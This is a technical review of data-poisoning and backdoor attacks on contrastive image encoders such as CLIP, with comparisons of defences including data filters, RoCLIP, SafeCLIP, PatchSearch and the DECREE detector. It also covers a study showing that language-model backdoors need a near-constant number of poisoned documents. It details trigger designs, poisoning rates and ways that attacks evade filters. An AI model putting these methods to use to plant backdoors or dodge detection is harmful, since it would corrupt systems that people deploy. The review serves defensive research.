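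*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) describes an attack on single photographs. The attacker joins the target photograph to a photograph of the target class, side by side or one above the other, and adds many such pairs to the training set. The attacker needs some photographs of the target class (50 in the paper's tests) but doesn't need to know the training data, the network or the loss.

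At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack succeeded in between 40% and 100% of trials, depending on the dataset. Each figure comes from only ten trials, mostly with images 32 pixels wide. In one test that used the full ImageNet dataset for training, the attack succeeded in seven of ten trials. As with BadEncoder, success depended on the user's classifier recognising the attacker's reference photographs. When the target class was "dog", which the classifier got right only half the time, the attack succeeded in 11% of trials.

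Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, developed the idea into a backdoor called CorruptEncoder. They cut the object out of a reference photograph and placed it, together with the trigger, on an unrelated background. For a crop of size $s$, let $p_1(s)$ be the chance that it falls inside the object and misses the trigger, and $p_2(s)$ the chance that it contains the trigger and none of the object. Averaged over all crop sizes up to the largest, $S$, the chance of getting the useful combination is

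$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Zhang and colleagues arranged the pictures to make $p$ large. They used three reference photographs and 650 poisoned images, which made up 0.5% of the training data. The attack success rate was 96.2% when the user's task had the same hundred categories as the training data, and between 72.1% and 89.9% on three other tasks. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed.

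They also tested whether the attack depended on random cropping. When they trained without it, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 2.0%, but the encoder's accuracy also fell by about half, so the result isn't conclusive. In a better test, they kept random cropping but forced the two crops to lie close together, so that both usually showed the same part of the picture. The success rate fell to 0.9%, while accuracy dropped only from 61.2% to 56.3%. The encoder still worked fairly well, so the attack most likely failed because the crops were no longer separate.

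### Triggers pasted onto the target class

The earliest image-only backdoor pasted a small coloured square onto photographs of the target class, instead of arranging pictures in the way described above. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) applied the square to about 650 photographs, half of that class's images in the dataset, which was also a rate of 0.5%. The paper reports how many triggered test images the classifier wrongly assigned to the target class. The test set has 5,000 images, 50 of which belong to that class, so these counts can be converted to rates.

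For MoCo v2, a contrastive method, the average count was 461, or about 9% of the images from other classes. For BYOL, which pulls two views together without pushing other images apart, it was 1,442, or 29%. Clean encoders made this mistake on about 20 images. The count varied widely between targets. With a third method, MSF, it was 14 for Rottweilers and 2,520 for ambulances, so an attacker who tried this once could get almost nothing or a fairly strong backdoor.

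Saha and colleagues concluded that the square has to appear in both crops of an image for the attack to work. When they forced it to appear in only one, the average count for MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52. Their explanation is that the encoder learns to detect the square because it always looks the same and is therefore easy to match, and comes to associate it with the target class because it appears only on images of that class.

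This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' account because the pictures are different. In Saha and colleagues' test, the view with the square usually also showed part of the animal or vehicle, so training could match the two views without using the square. CorruptEncoder's pictures can produce one view with only the object and another with only the trigger, so training can only match the object to the trigger.

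Both explanations suggest that training methods that don't compare two crops should be less affected. Saha and colleagues tried two older such methods, and the attack had little effect, but the resulting encoders were only about 20% accurate. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, was much more accurate and resisted the attack fairly well, with an average of 82 wrong images. But Saha and colleagues fine-tuned that whole model and left the others frozen, so the fine-tuning may explain some of its resistance.

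### Triggers that survive cropping

Cropping during training often removes a small square trigger from an image. The CTRL attack, introduced in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022), uses a faint repeating pattern that covers the whole image, so nearly every crop contains it. The attacker adds the pattern to photographs of the target class without changing them in any other way.

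Li and colleagues explain the attack with a simplified model in which a triggered picture's embedding is a mixture, $(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r)$, where $x$ is the original picture, $r$ is the trigger and $\alpha$ is the trigger's share. Writing $x^+$ and $r^+$ for the same things in the second view, the similarity between the two views is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+)+\alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+)+f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

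Training raises the whole sum, so it tends to raise the part in square brackets, which is the similarity between the trigger and pictures of the target class. The weight on this similarity, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, is small when the trigger is very faint or when it almost hides the picture. In the experiments, the success rate also rose and then fell as the trigger got stronger.

Li and colleagues state in their summary that the attack succeeds at least 99% of the time with a poisoning rate of at most 1%. That figure comes from CIFAR-10, the simplest dataset, in tests where the trigger was five times as strong at the time of use as in the training data. With their default strength, the success rate was 62% to 85% on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method, and 20% to 39% on a hundred ImageNet categories. Success also depended heavily on the poisoning rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the attack succeeded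 only 12% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small images.

In the CTRL tests, the backdoor weakened only slightly when the user fine-tuned the whole model. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.3% to 71.7%.

A web contributor usually can't know which classes a later user will choose, but the backdoor may still do harm. When Li and colleagues targeted "truck" and then trained a classifier on a dataset without that class, it tended to label triggered images as buses, pickup trucks or trains. In one such test, accuracy was 55.7% on clean images and 20.5% on triggered ones. Saha and colleagues found something similar with all thousand ImageNet classes. They targeted Rottweilers, and the classifier labeled many triggered images as other dog breeds.

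### Rates, knowledge and success compared

None of these attackers knew the network's design or had any control over its training. They needed different kinds and amounts of material.

| Attack | Training data | Poisoning rate | What the attacker needs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, one photograph | Image and text | 0.0001% | The photograph, and captions that name the target class | 40% of models |
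| Carlini and Terzis, backdoor | Image and text | 0.01% | Varied photographs, and captions that name the target class | About 50% |
| Huang and colleagues, backdoor | Image and text | 0.01% | The same, plus the wording of the class descriptions | 100% (ResNet-50) |
| Liu and colleagues, one photograph | Images | 1% | The photograph, and 50 images of the target class | 40% to 100% of trials |
| Zhang and colleagues, backdoor | Images | 0.5% | 3 images of the target class, and unrelated backgrounds | 72% to 96% |
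| Saha and colleagues, backdoor | Images | 0.5% | About 650 images of the target class | 9% to 29% on average |
| Li and colleagues, backdoor | Images | 1% | Hundreds of images of the target class | 20% to 85% |

The results differ most clearly between image-only and captioned training data. Backdoor attacks on image-only training used 50 to 100 times the poisoning rate that Carlini and Terzis needed with captions, and most of them still worked less reliably than the one in the replication. An attacker can state the false association directly in a caption, but without captions has to rely on how training crops or matches the images.

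Smaller differences in the table are less meaningful because the tests used different datasets and training methods. Zhang and colleagues compared four image-only attacks in one set-up and measured success rates of 96.2% for CorruptEncoder, 76.7% for PoisonedEncoder, 28.8% for CTRL and 5.5% for Saha and colleagues' attack. But Li and colleagues had measured a success rate of about 1% for PoisonedEncoder on a hundred ImageNet categories. PoisonedEncoder was designed to change the label of one photograph, and its success rate as a backdoor seems to depend heavily on how researchers adapt it. In both comparisons, the researchers' own attack had the highest success rate.

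### Whether the share or the number matters

Conceptual Captions has 3 million pairs, and OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million. A poisoning rate of 0.01% means

$$3{,}000{,}000\times 0.0001=300 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 400{,}000{,}000\times 0.0001=40{,}000$$

One person could post 300 captioned pictures in a few days. Posting 40,000 would take much more work, though an organised group could do it. The image-only attacks would be harder still, because they would need 2 million pictures to make up 0.5% of a 400-million-image dataset. Large datasets give some protection if success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. But if it depends on the number of poisoned items, 300 might be enough for CLIP too, and a larger dataset would mainly give the attacker more places to put them.

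Carlini and Terzis repeated targeted poisoning on a set of 15 million captioned images. Fifteen poisoned pairs, the same share as three in 3 million, succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 40% on the smaller set. If success depended only on the share of poisoned pairs, the two rates should have been equal, and if it depended only on their number, the larger set should have had the higher rate. The captions in the two datasets also differ, and the gap could be partly chance, since it amounts to about 13 successes against 6 if each rate comes from 32 models.

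They then tested this more directly by fixing the number of poisoned pairs and changing the amount of clean data. To save computing time, they trained eight models per setting and measured how similar triggered images became, which closely tracks the success rate. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, its strength stayed about the same in datasets of up to a million pairs but was lower at two and three million.

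Over most of that range, the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share of the dataset. But the datasets were slightly too small to rule out a minimum share. The backdoor with 75 pairs still worked in a dataset of 1 million, a share of 0.0075%, but had weakened by 2 million. If a minimum share explains this, a backdoor with 300 pairs would still work at 4 million and weaken only beyond that, and the largest dataset tested had 3 million.

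Saha and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that the number of poisoned images alone determines how well an attack works. They attacked the Rottweiler class with the same trigger and training method, first on a hundred ImageNet categories and then on all thousand. In the larger test they poisoned about 1,300 images instead of 650, but these made up only 0.1% of the training data, down from 0.5%. The share of triggered images classified as Rottweilers fell from about 9% to 2%. The extra classes included many other dogs, and some triggered images were misclassified as those instead, so this comparison is confounded too.

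The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, less than a twentieth of the share for the smallest.

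This is much better evidence than exists for encoders, because the amount of clean data varied widely while the number of poisoned documents stayed the same. But it can't be applied directly to CLIP. A language model learns from every word fragment in a document, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 fragments, whereas a poisoned pair gives CLIP a single match to learn. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues planted another backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, and its success rate slowly declined as they continued training on clean text. A large encoder could similarly lose a backdoor if it was trained on the poisoned items early and on much more clean data afterwards.

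Batch size is another reason for caution. Carlini and Terzis used batches of 1,024 pairs in all their experiments, while OpenAI used 32,768 for CLIP. Because the loss is averaged over the batch, a lone poisoned pair would have about one thirty-second as much weight in a CLIP training step as in one of theirs. The number of steps that include a poisoned pair would hardly change. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of such steps is what matters, at least for language models, but none of these studies tested this by varying the batch size for an encoder.

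A backdoor like Carlini and Terzis's in an encoder trained on 400 million pairs would plausibly take between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands of poisoned pairs. The upper estimate is about 130 times the lower one, enough to separate an attack that one person could carry out as a hobby from one that would need a funded operation.

### Small datasets and weak encoders

The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the encoders are small and inaccurate. In the replication on Conceptual Captions, the ResNet-50 model with the 100% attack success rate classified only 17.0% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly in zero-shot use, and the vision transformers about 15%, compared with 76.2% for OpenAI's best CLIP model. The replication's models are too inaccurate to use in a product, so these experiments don't show what happens in the encoders that people actually download.

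Huang and colleagues also poisoned 0.01% of CC12M, a larger set of about 12 million captioned images, and the checkerboard again worked on 100% of test images. On RedCaps, another large captioned set, it worked on 96.9%. Accuracy on ordinary images was better, at 27.1% and 29.9%, but far below CLIP's. Because the poisoning rate stayed at 0.01%, these results don't show whether a fixed number of pairs would have been enough.

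The largest training set in any of these encoder experiments had 15 million pairs, less than 4% of the number used to train CLIP and 0.15% of the 10 billion images used to train SigLIP 2. The obvious reason for the smaller datasets is computing time. Carlini and Terzis needed about 600 GPU hours to train each model on the 15-million-pair dataset, so training 32 of them would take more than 19,000 hours.

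It isn't clear whether better encoders would be easier or harder to poison. An encoder that has learned more about ordinary pictures might rely less on a checkerboard trigger. But Carlini and Terzis found that larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. PoisonedEncoder also did worst on the classes that the user's classifier recognised poorly, so a more accurate encoder could make that attack more effective.

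None of these experiments poisoned the training of the newest encoders, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, so their vulnerability to such attacks is uncertain. SigLIP 2 learns from captions, so false captions could in principle corrupt its training as they did CLIP's. DINOv3 uses no captions, but like BYOL it trains one network to match another, and BYOL was the most vulnerable of the six methods in Saha and colleagues' tests.

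## Experiments on cleaning the data before training

A provider that has collected poisoned pictures from the web can remove them before training the encoder it releases. It can also change the training method to reduce the poison's effect. Both defences need the training data, so the traffic-sign firm can't apply either to an encoder it has downloaded. The firm benefits only if the provider used such a defence and can show that it did.

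It is hard to show that a provider filtered its training data, because the firm reusing the encoder cannot check this claim any more than other claims about how the encoder was trained. The cryptographic proofs of training that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss could in principle cover filtering too, but a republisher could still alter the weights afterwards.

### Finding poisoned images by their neighbours

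Huang and colleagues built a filter for captioned images and tested it on the attacks in their replication. The provider first trains CLIP on the suspect data in the normal way and uses it to embed every image. Images with the same trigger end up close to one another and far from clean images. The provider then compares each image with a random batch of 2,048 items and finds its 16 nearest neighbours among the batch's image and caption embeddings. Writing $d_k(q)$ for the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(q)$ for the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours, the score is

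$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

An ordinary image scores about 1, because its neighbours are about as isolated as it is. If an image is 0.6 away from its 16th nearest neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 0.3 away from its own 16th nearest neighbour, the image scores 2. The provider removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new encoder from scratch on the rest.

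The random batches matter because poisoned images are neighbours of one another. In the whole dataset, a poisoned image would have a couple of hundred others close by and might not look isolated at all. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, however, the chance that a batch of 1,024 contains no poisoned item is

$$0.9999^{1024}\approx 0.90$$

If a batch contains a poisoned image, the chance that the other 1,023 items are all clean is also about 90%. In the filter's batches of 2,048 items, the chance is about 81%, with only 0.2 other poisoned items on average. Because the attack poisons so few images, nearly all of a poisoned image's 16 neighbours are clean and far away, which makes it stand out.

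The table gives two measures of detection. The first is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. A filter that guesses at random would get 50%. The second is the share of clean images the provider would discard if it set the threshold to catch 95% of the poisoned ones.

| Attack | ResNet-50: poisoned image scores higher | ResNet-50: clean images lost | Vision transformer: poisoned image scores higher | Vision transformer: clean images lost |
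|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 99.9% | 0.25% | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Checkerboard, truthful captions | 97.1% | 11.2% | 71.5% | 79.1% |
| Colour filter | 99.6% | 0.27% | 97.7% | 12.8% |
| Faint overlaid cartoon | 99.9% | 0.03% | 88.4% | 62.7% |
| Three triggers, different targets | 98.7% | 4.4% | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| One targeted photograph | 99.96% | 0.06% | 98.5% | 5.7% |

The second measure is more useful because poisoned images are rare. In the ResNet-50 checkerboard test, about 230 of the 2.3 million images were poisoned. Catching 95% of them would remove about 219 poisoned images and 5,750 clean ones. A provider could easily do without those clean images, but it couldn't treat every flagged image as evidence of an attack.

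The filter did much worse with the vision transformer, especially against the "clean-label" attack, in which poisoned images have truthful captions. To catch 95% of those images, the provider would have to discard about four fifths of the clean data. This attack was the hardest to detect, but it was also one of the weaker ones on the transformer. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with a ResNet-50 and then training any other encoder on the cleaned data. That is sensible, but they report retraining results only for ResNet-50.

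For those results, they removed the top 10% of images, ranked by a refined version of the score that accounts for the local dimensionality of the data. Success rates fell below 1% for all attacks except the colour filter (9.6%) and the attack with three triggers and different targets (15.0%). Removing 1% of the data was enough to stop the ordinary checkerboard attack.

Removing 10% of the data did little harm, even though it deletes about a thousand images for every poisoned one at the lowest poisoning rate. In the checkerboard test, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. One reason for the small drop is that web data contains a lot of junk, such as "image no longer available" notices that still have the original caption. The filter also found an accidental trigger, a birthday cake, in the original dataset.

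Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four graphics processors. However, a provider that uses the filter this way has to train an encoder twice, and each training run took about 100 processor-hours.

### Changing how CLIP learns from captions

Two other methods try to stop the encoder from learning false associations from poisoned data. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP. On every third pass through the data, RoCLIP replaces each image's caption with the caption most similar to the image in a large random pool. Suppose an attacker has captioned a photograph of a deer as a truck. Early in training, the photograph's embedding is not yet close to captions about trucks, so the closest caption in the pool is more likely to be about deer or something unrelated than about trucks, and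 the replacement repeatedly interrupts the false association.

In a test with a million captioned images, the attacker changed the labels of 15 of 16 targeted photographs under ordinary training, but only two under RoCLIP. The success rate of a backdoor fell from 78% to zero. RoCLIP also crops and recolours images and swaps words in captions during training. In a smaller test, these random changes alone cut a backdoor's success rate from 42.3% to 0.33%, so the caption pool may not be needed against simple triggers.

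RoCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 6.6%, nearly a third lower than CLIP's 9.6%, although Yang and colleagues describe the two models' zero-shot accuracy as similar. Linear probes were more accurate with RoCLIP than with CLIP on most tasks, mainly because of RoCLIP's random changes to images and captions.

*Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) describes the same team's second method, SafeCLIP, which is meant to avoid this loss. The team found that after one pass of ordinary training at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the similarity between image and caption no longer separated poisoned pairs from clean ones. SafeCLIP therefore starts by training on images and captions separately. If a cat image has a caption about a plane, this moves the image towards other cat images and the caption towards other captions about planes. SafeCLIP then trains on the pairs once, at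 a hundredth of the usual learning rate, and measures how well each image matches its caption.

SafeCLIP puts image-caption pairs that match very well into a "safe" set and the rest into a "risky" set. It matches images to captions only in the safe set, which it gradually enlarges. It still uses the risky images and captions, but separately from each other. Yang and colleagues report that this reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to zero, and that of several backdoors from as high as 100% to zero, without harming accuracy.

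Huang and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested both methods against more triggers, using ResNet-50:

| Attack | Ordinary training | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Retrained after removing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Checkerboard, truthful captions | 95.0% | 0% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Colour filter | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
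| Faint overlaid cartoon | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, different targets | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% |

SafeCLIP kept its accuracy in these tests, but RoCLIP's fell to between 12% and 13%. SafeCLIP's weakness against poisoned images with truthful captions makes sense, because it looks for images and captions that don't match. Its score ranked those poisoned images slightly worse than chance.

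Both methods also failed to protect the one targeted photograph in this comparison, which contradicts the original papers. A single photograph is weak evidence against RoCLIP's result on 16, and the two groups used different amounts of data. The backdoor results are more informative, though each group found its own method best.

A provider can combine these methods. When Huang and colleagues removed 10% of the data and then added separate training on images to the usual CLIP loss, every attack's success rate fell to 0.3% or less. Accuracy rose slightly, to about 17.5%.

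### Searching unlabelled images for a patch

Image-only datasets have no captions to compare with the pictures. For these, *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) introduces PatchSearch, which looks for small patches that have an unusually large effect on the encoder. Like the neighbour filter, it first trains an encoder on the suspect data. It then sorts the images into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings.

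For a given image, PatchSearch finds the small region that did most to place it in its cluster. It pastes that region onto 1,000 other images and counts how many of them move to the first image's cluster. A trigger moves many more images than a patch of fur or grass does. To save time, the method scores a couple of images from each cluster, drops the least suspicious quarter of the clusters, and repeats, so that it scores only about 6% of the dataset. It then uses the 20 most suspicious patches to train a small classifier that checks every image.

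On a 127,000-image dataset poisoned with Saha and colleagues' coloured square, PatchSearch found about 98% of the poisoned images, but roughly half of the images it removed were clean. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 0.7% for BYOL and from 34.5% to 0.8% for a vision transformer. Clean encoders score about 0.5%, so little or none of the backdoor remained. When Tejankar and colleagues ran PatchSearch on a clean dataset, it removed about 5% of the images and slightly lowered accuracy.

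They also tried a simpler defence called i-CutMix, which pastes a random piece of another picture into each training image. It cut the transformer's attack success rate from 34.5% to 4.9% and raised accuracy on ordinary images from 70.6% to 75.6%. Pasting in black boxes or random noise gave almost no protection. This fits their explanation that real pieces of other pictures push the encoder to use the whole image instead of one small region. Because i-CutMix also improves accuracy, even a provider that isn't worried about attacks has a good reason to use it.

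PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, it found 83.7% of the images poisoned with the coloured square but only 37.1% of those poisoned by CorruptEncoder. They suggest that the varied backgrounds in CorruptEncoder's pictures make its triggers harder to find. When they replaced the patch with a large, faint pattern, PatchSearch found 17 of 650 poisoned images. Without filtering, the pattern worked 71.7% of the time.

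### Changing the cropping or the training schedule

PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder exploit random cropping, so an obvious defence is to train without it. In a test by Liu and colleagues, this reduced PoisonedEncoder's success from eight of ten trials to one, but it also lowered accuracy from about 71% to 39%. Stopping training early also weakened the attack and reduced accuracy.

Another option is to train an ensemble, similar to Levine and Feizi's certified voting defence. Liu and colleagues trained 100 encoders, each on 500 randomly chosen images, and combined the votes of the classifiers built on them. The attack failed in every trial, but accuracy fell to 43% because each encoder was trained on only 1% of the data.

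Zhang and colleagues found a better compromise with localized cropping, their method of keeping the two crops close together. It takes the first crop at random, enlarges that region slightly, and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region. The amount of enlargement matters a lot:

| Enlargement | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 56.3% | 0.9% |
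| 30% | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 61.0% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary random cropping | 61.2% | 89.9% |

In this test, nearly complete protection lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. A provider competing on accuracy might well not accept that loss, particularly if it has no evidence that anyone has poisoned its data.

Localized cropping could also strengthen a different attack. Saha and colleagues found that their attack worked much better when its coloured square appeared in both crops, and crops taken close together would both contain the square more often. This remains a guess, because Zhang and colleagues tested the defence only against versions of CorruptEncoder.

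### Higher poisoning rates, informed attackers and larger datasets

An attacker could try to defeat the neighbour filter by adding enough poisoned images to become one another's neighbours in every batch. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a batch of 2,048 contains about 100 poisoned images, yet the filter still ranked nearly all of them above the clean images. The batch argument can't explain this result, but Huang and colleagues also observe that the regions around poisoned images are sparser than those around clean images, which may be part of the reason.

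When 10% of the data was poisoned, the score fell to 63%, not much better than chance, but comparing each image with 256 neighbours instead of 16 restored it to 99.99%. Few attackers could poison that much of a web-scale dataset. SafeCLIP is designed for a much lower rate, on the assumption that backdoor attackers control at most 0.15% of the data.

Attackers who know the filter are a more serious concern. Huang and colleagues tested one who adds the outlier score to the training loss to make poisoned images look ordinary, and the filter detected this attack even more reliably. But a web contributor can't change the loss, and would be more likely to change the pictures. That approach defeated PatchSearch. It also defeated a simple filter that Liu and colleagues tried against PoisonedEncoder, which grouped images by their pixels. Slightly cropping the photographs before joining them let nearly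 all the poisoned images through. The neighbour filter may be harder to evade, but a test by its own designers against one unrealistic attack is weak evidence of that.

The largest datasets in these filtering tests had about 12 million captioned images, roughly a thousandth of the number used to train SigLIP 2. The filter should scale to more images because it compares each one with a batch of fixed size. At the speed Huang and colleagues report, scoring 10 billion images would take about 4,300 processor-hours. Training a full-sized encoder just to run the filter would take far more processor time.

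A provider could save money by filtering with a smaller encoder, but the filter can find a backdoor only if that encoder has learned it, and a small encoder might not learn a backdoor that the full-sized one would. Carlini and Terzis found that their smallest models never learned the backdoor. Tejankar and colleagues found that one of their encoders learned the trigger too weakly for PatchSearch to detect, so they filtered the data with a more vulnerable encoder.

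Detection was also less reliable on the larger datasets when the captions were truthful. The chance that a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one fell from 97% on Conceptual Captions to about 89% on CC12M and RedCaps, and the attack still worked more than 90% of the time.

Deleting 10% of a 10-billion-image dataset would remove a billion images, which can include genuine pictures that look like outliers because they are unusual. In the tests on Conceptual Captions, average linear-probe accuracy over seven tasks usually fell by less than one percentage point, but once by three. Those tasks cover mostly common subjects, so they might not reveal a loss of rare ones, such as unusual road signs or uncommon diseases.

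## Tests of detectors that examine the encoder

The traffic-sign firm has the encoder's weights and can run any image through them. The proofs about undetectable backdoors don't rule out finding a backdoor in a trained encoder this way. Most detectors of this kind use trigger inversion, which means they search for a small pattern that behaves like a trigger.

### Why scanners built for classifiers fall short

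Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, examines classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes other images get that class's label. In a clean traffic-sign classifier, it may take a large pattern to make every other sign get a speed-limit label. A backdoor lets a small pattern change the label, so the pattern for the attacker's class is much smaller than the rest. Neural Cleanse calculates an anomaly index, which measures how far a pattern's size is from the typical size, and flags the classifier if an unusually small pattern has an index above 2.

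The user of MNTD, another classifier scanner, trains thousands of clean and backdoored models, then trains a classifier to tell them apart.

Jia and colleagues tried both methods on classifiers built on BadEncoder's altered encoders, and neither detected the backdoor. They also adapted MNTD to examine the encoder itself, but its accuracy was low.

In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) had slightly more success with Neural Cleanse. They planted a backdoor in a small encoder, using a photograph of the house number 1 as the reference image, and trained classifiers on it for three tasks. They then scanned each classifier with Neural Cleanse and with ABS, which scores each classifier by the success rate of the best trigger it can reconstruct.

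| Classifier's task | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, the attacker's target | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Everyday objects | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners found the backdoor only through the task that the attacker had targeted. Anyone checking the encoder for all its users would have to guess that task and obtain labelled data for it. Neural Cleanse's score of 2.18 is only just above the threshold, so small differences in set-up might explain why Jia and colleagues found nothing.

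MNTD also requires a lot of training time. According to Feng and colleagues, training one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning takes 48 hours, and MNTD requires 2,048 backdoored encoders and as many clean ones. Training the backdoored encoders in sequence would take about 11 years.

### How DECREE searches for a trigger

Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to scan an encoder without labels or knowledge of the attacker's task. It relies on a side effect of attacks such as BadEncoder, which give every image containing the trigger nearly the same embedding. In a test with 1,024 photographs, the average cosine similarity between embeddings in a backdoored encoder was 0.2442 without the trigger and 0.9904 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the average only from 0.2193 to 0.2922.

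DECREE doesn't know the trigger, so it searches for any small pattern that has this effect. It adjusts a pattern $t$ and a mask $a$, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). An image $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,t$$

The search looks for the smallest mask that makes the altered images' embeddings almost identical:

$$\min_{a,\,t}\ \|a\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x'_p),\,f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

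Here $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, $f$ is the encoder and $N$ is the number of images in a batch. A solution always exists, because a pattern that covers the whole picture makes all the images identical, but a much smaller pattern is enough if the encoder is backdoored. DECREE divides the mask's size by the largest size an input could have and flags the encoder if the result, which is roughly the share of the picture that the pattern replaces, is below 0.1.

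DECREE's score averaged 0.037 when the real trigger was a white square covering 9.8% of the image. The pattern it found was smaller than the trigger, probably because the encoder had learned to respond to only part of the square. Green and purple squares scored just over 0.08, still below the threshold but much closer to it.

The search is quick because there is only one pattern to find instead of one per class. It took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders, while the classifier scanners took 2 to 10 minutes, plus more than an hour to train a classifier first. The search also needs few images, since using 50 instead of 1,000 barely changed the score.

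### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. Most of the backdoors came from BadEncoder, and the rest from Carlini and Terzis's poisoned captions.

| Encoders and attack | Backdoored encoders caught | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small encoders trained on CIFAR-10, BadEncoder | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
| ImageNet encoder, BadEncoder | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
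| CLIP, BadEncoder | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, poisoned captions | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 330 of 333 | 2 of 111 |

Overall accuracy was 98.9%. All three misses were caption attacks aimed at the word "one". Feng and colleagues suggest that caption attacks are harder to detect because a single attack uses many different sentences as targets, so the triggered embeddings are less tightly packed.

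DECREE normally searches with a small sample of the encoder's own training images, which a user may not have. When Feng and colleagues scanned encoders trained on CIFAR-10 with images from STL10, a different dataset, the scores still clearly separated clean encoders from backdoored ones. The CLIP tests also did not use the encoder's training data, which OpenAI never released.

The tests were in one respect easier than a real search would be, because Feng and colleagues included BadEncoder models only if the attack success rate was at least 99% and set a minimum strength for the caption attacks. The results therefore show how well DECREE finds strong backdoors of two known kinds, nearly all triggered by a visible patch.

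### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

In the experiment, three quarters of the encoders had a backdoor. Suppose instead that one public encoder in 1,000 has one, and that DECREE performs as well as it did in the test. It catches 330/333, or 99.1%, of the bad encoders and flags 2/111, or 1.8%, of the good ones. The chance that a flagged encoder is really backdoored is then

$$\frac{0.991\times 0.001}{0.991\times 0.001+0.018\times 0.999}\approx 0.05$$

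If 100 out of 100,000 encoders were backdoored, DECREE would flag about 99 of them and about 1,800 of the clean ones, so only about 5% of its alarms would be true. This figure is uncertain because it is based on just two false alarms among 111 clean encoders. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 6%, which would put the share of true alarms anywhere from about 30% down to 2%.

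An alarm would still be useful. It would raise the estimated chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 5%, and a firm that can easily switch encoders might reasonably do so. But an alarm alone would not justify accusing a provider. A pass would lower the estimated chance to about 1 in 110,000, but only if real attackers used the same kinds of backdoor as the experiment.

### Triggered embeddings that don't crowd together

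DECREE does less well against attacks that don't crowd triggered embeddings together or don't use a patch. Feng and colleagues tried three attacks that only add images to the training data. DECREE caught CorruptEncoder, with a score of about 0.08. It missed Saha and colleagues' attack, which uses a coloured square, and CTRL, which uses a faint repeating pattern. Both scored about 0.23. Feng and colleagues attribute the first miss to the attack's low success rate (under 10%) and the second to a trigger that covers the whole image.

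They also tested an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The attack trained the encoder to keep triggered embeddings apart while pulling them towards the reference image. The score rose to 0.14, so DECREE missed the backdoor, but the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. A milder version kept a success rate of 93.6% but scored 0.084, and DECREE detected it. A stronger version succeeded only 31% of the time.

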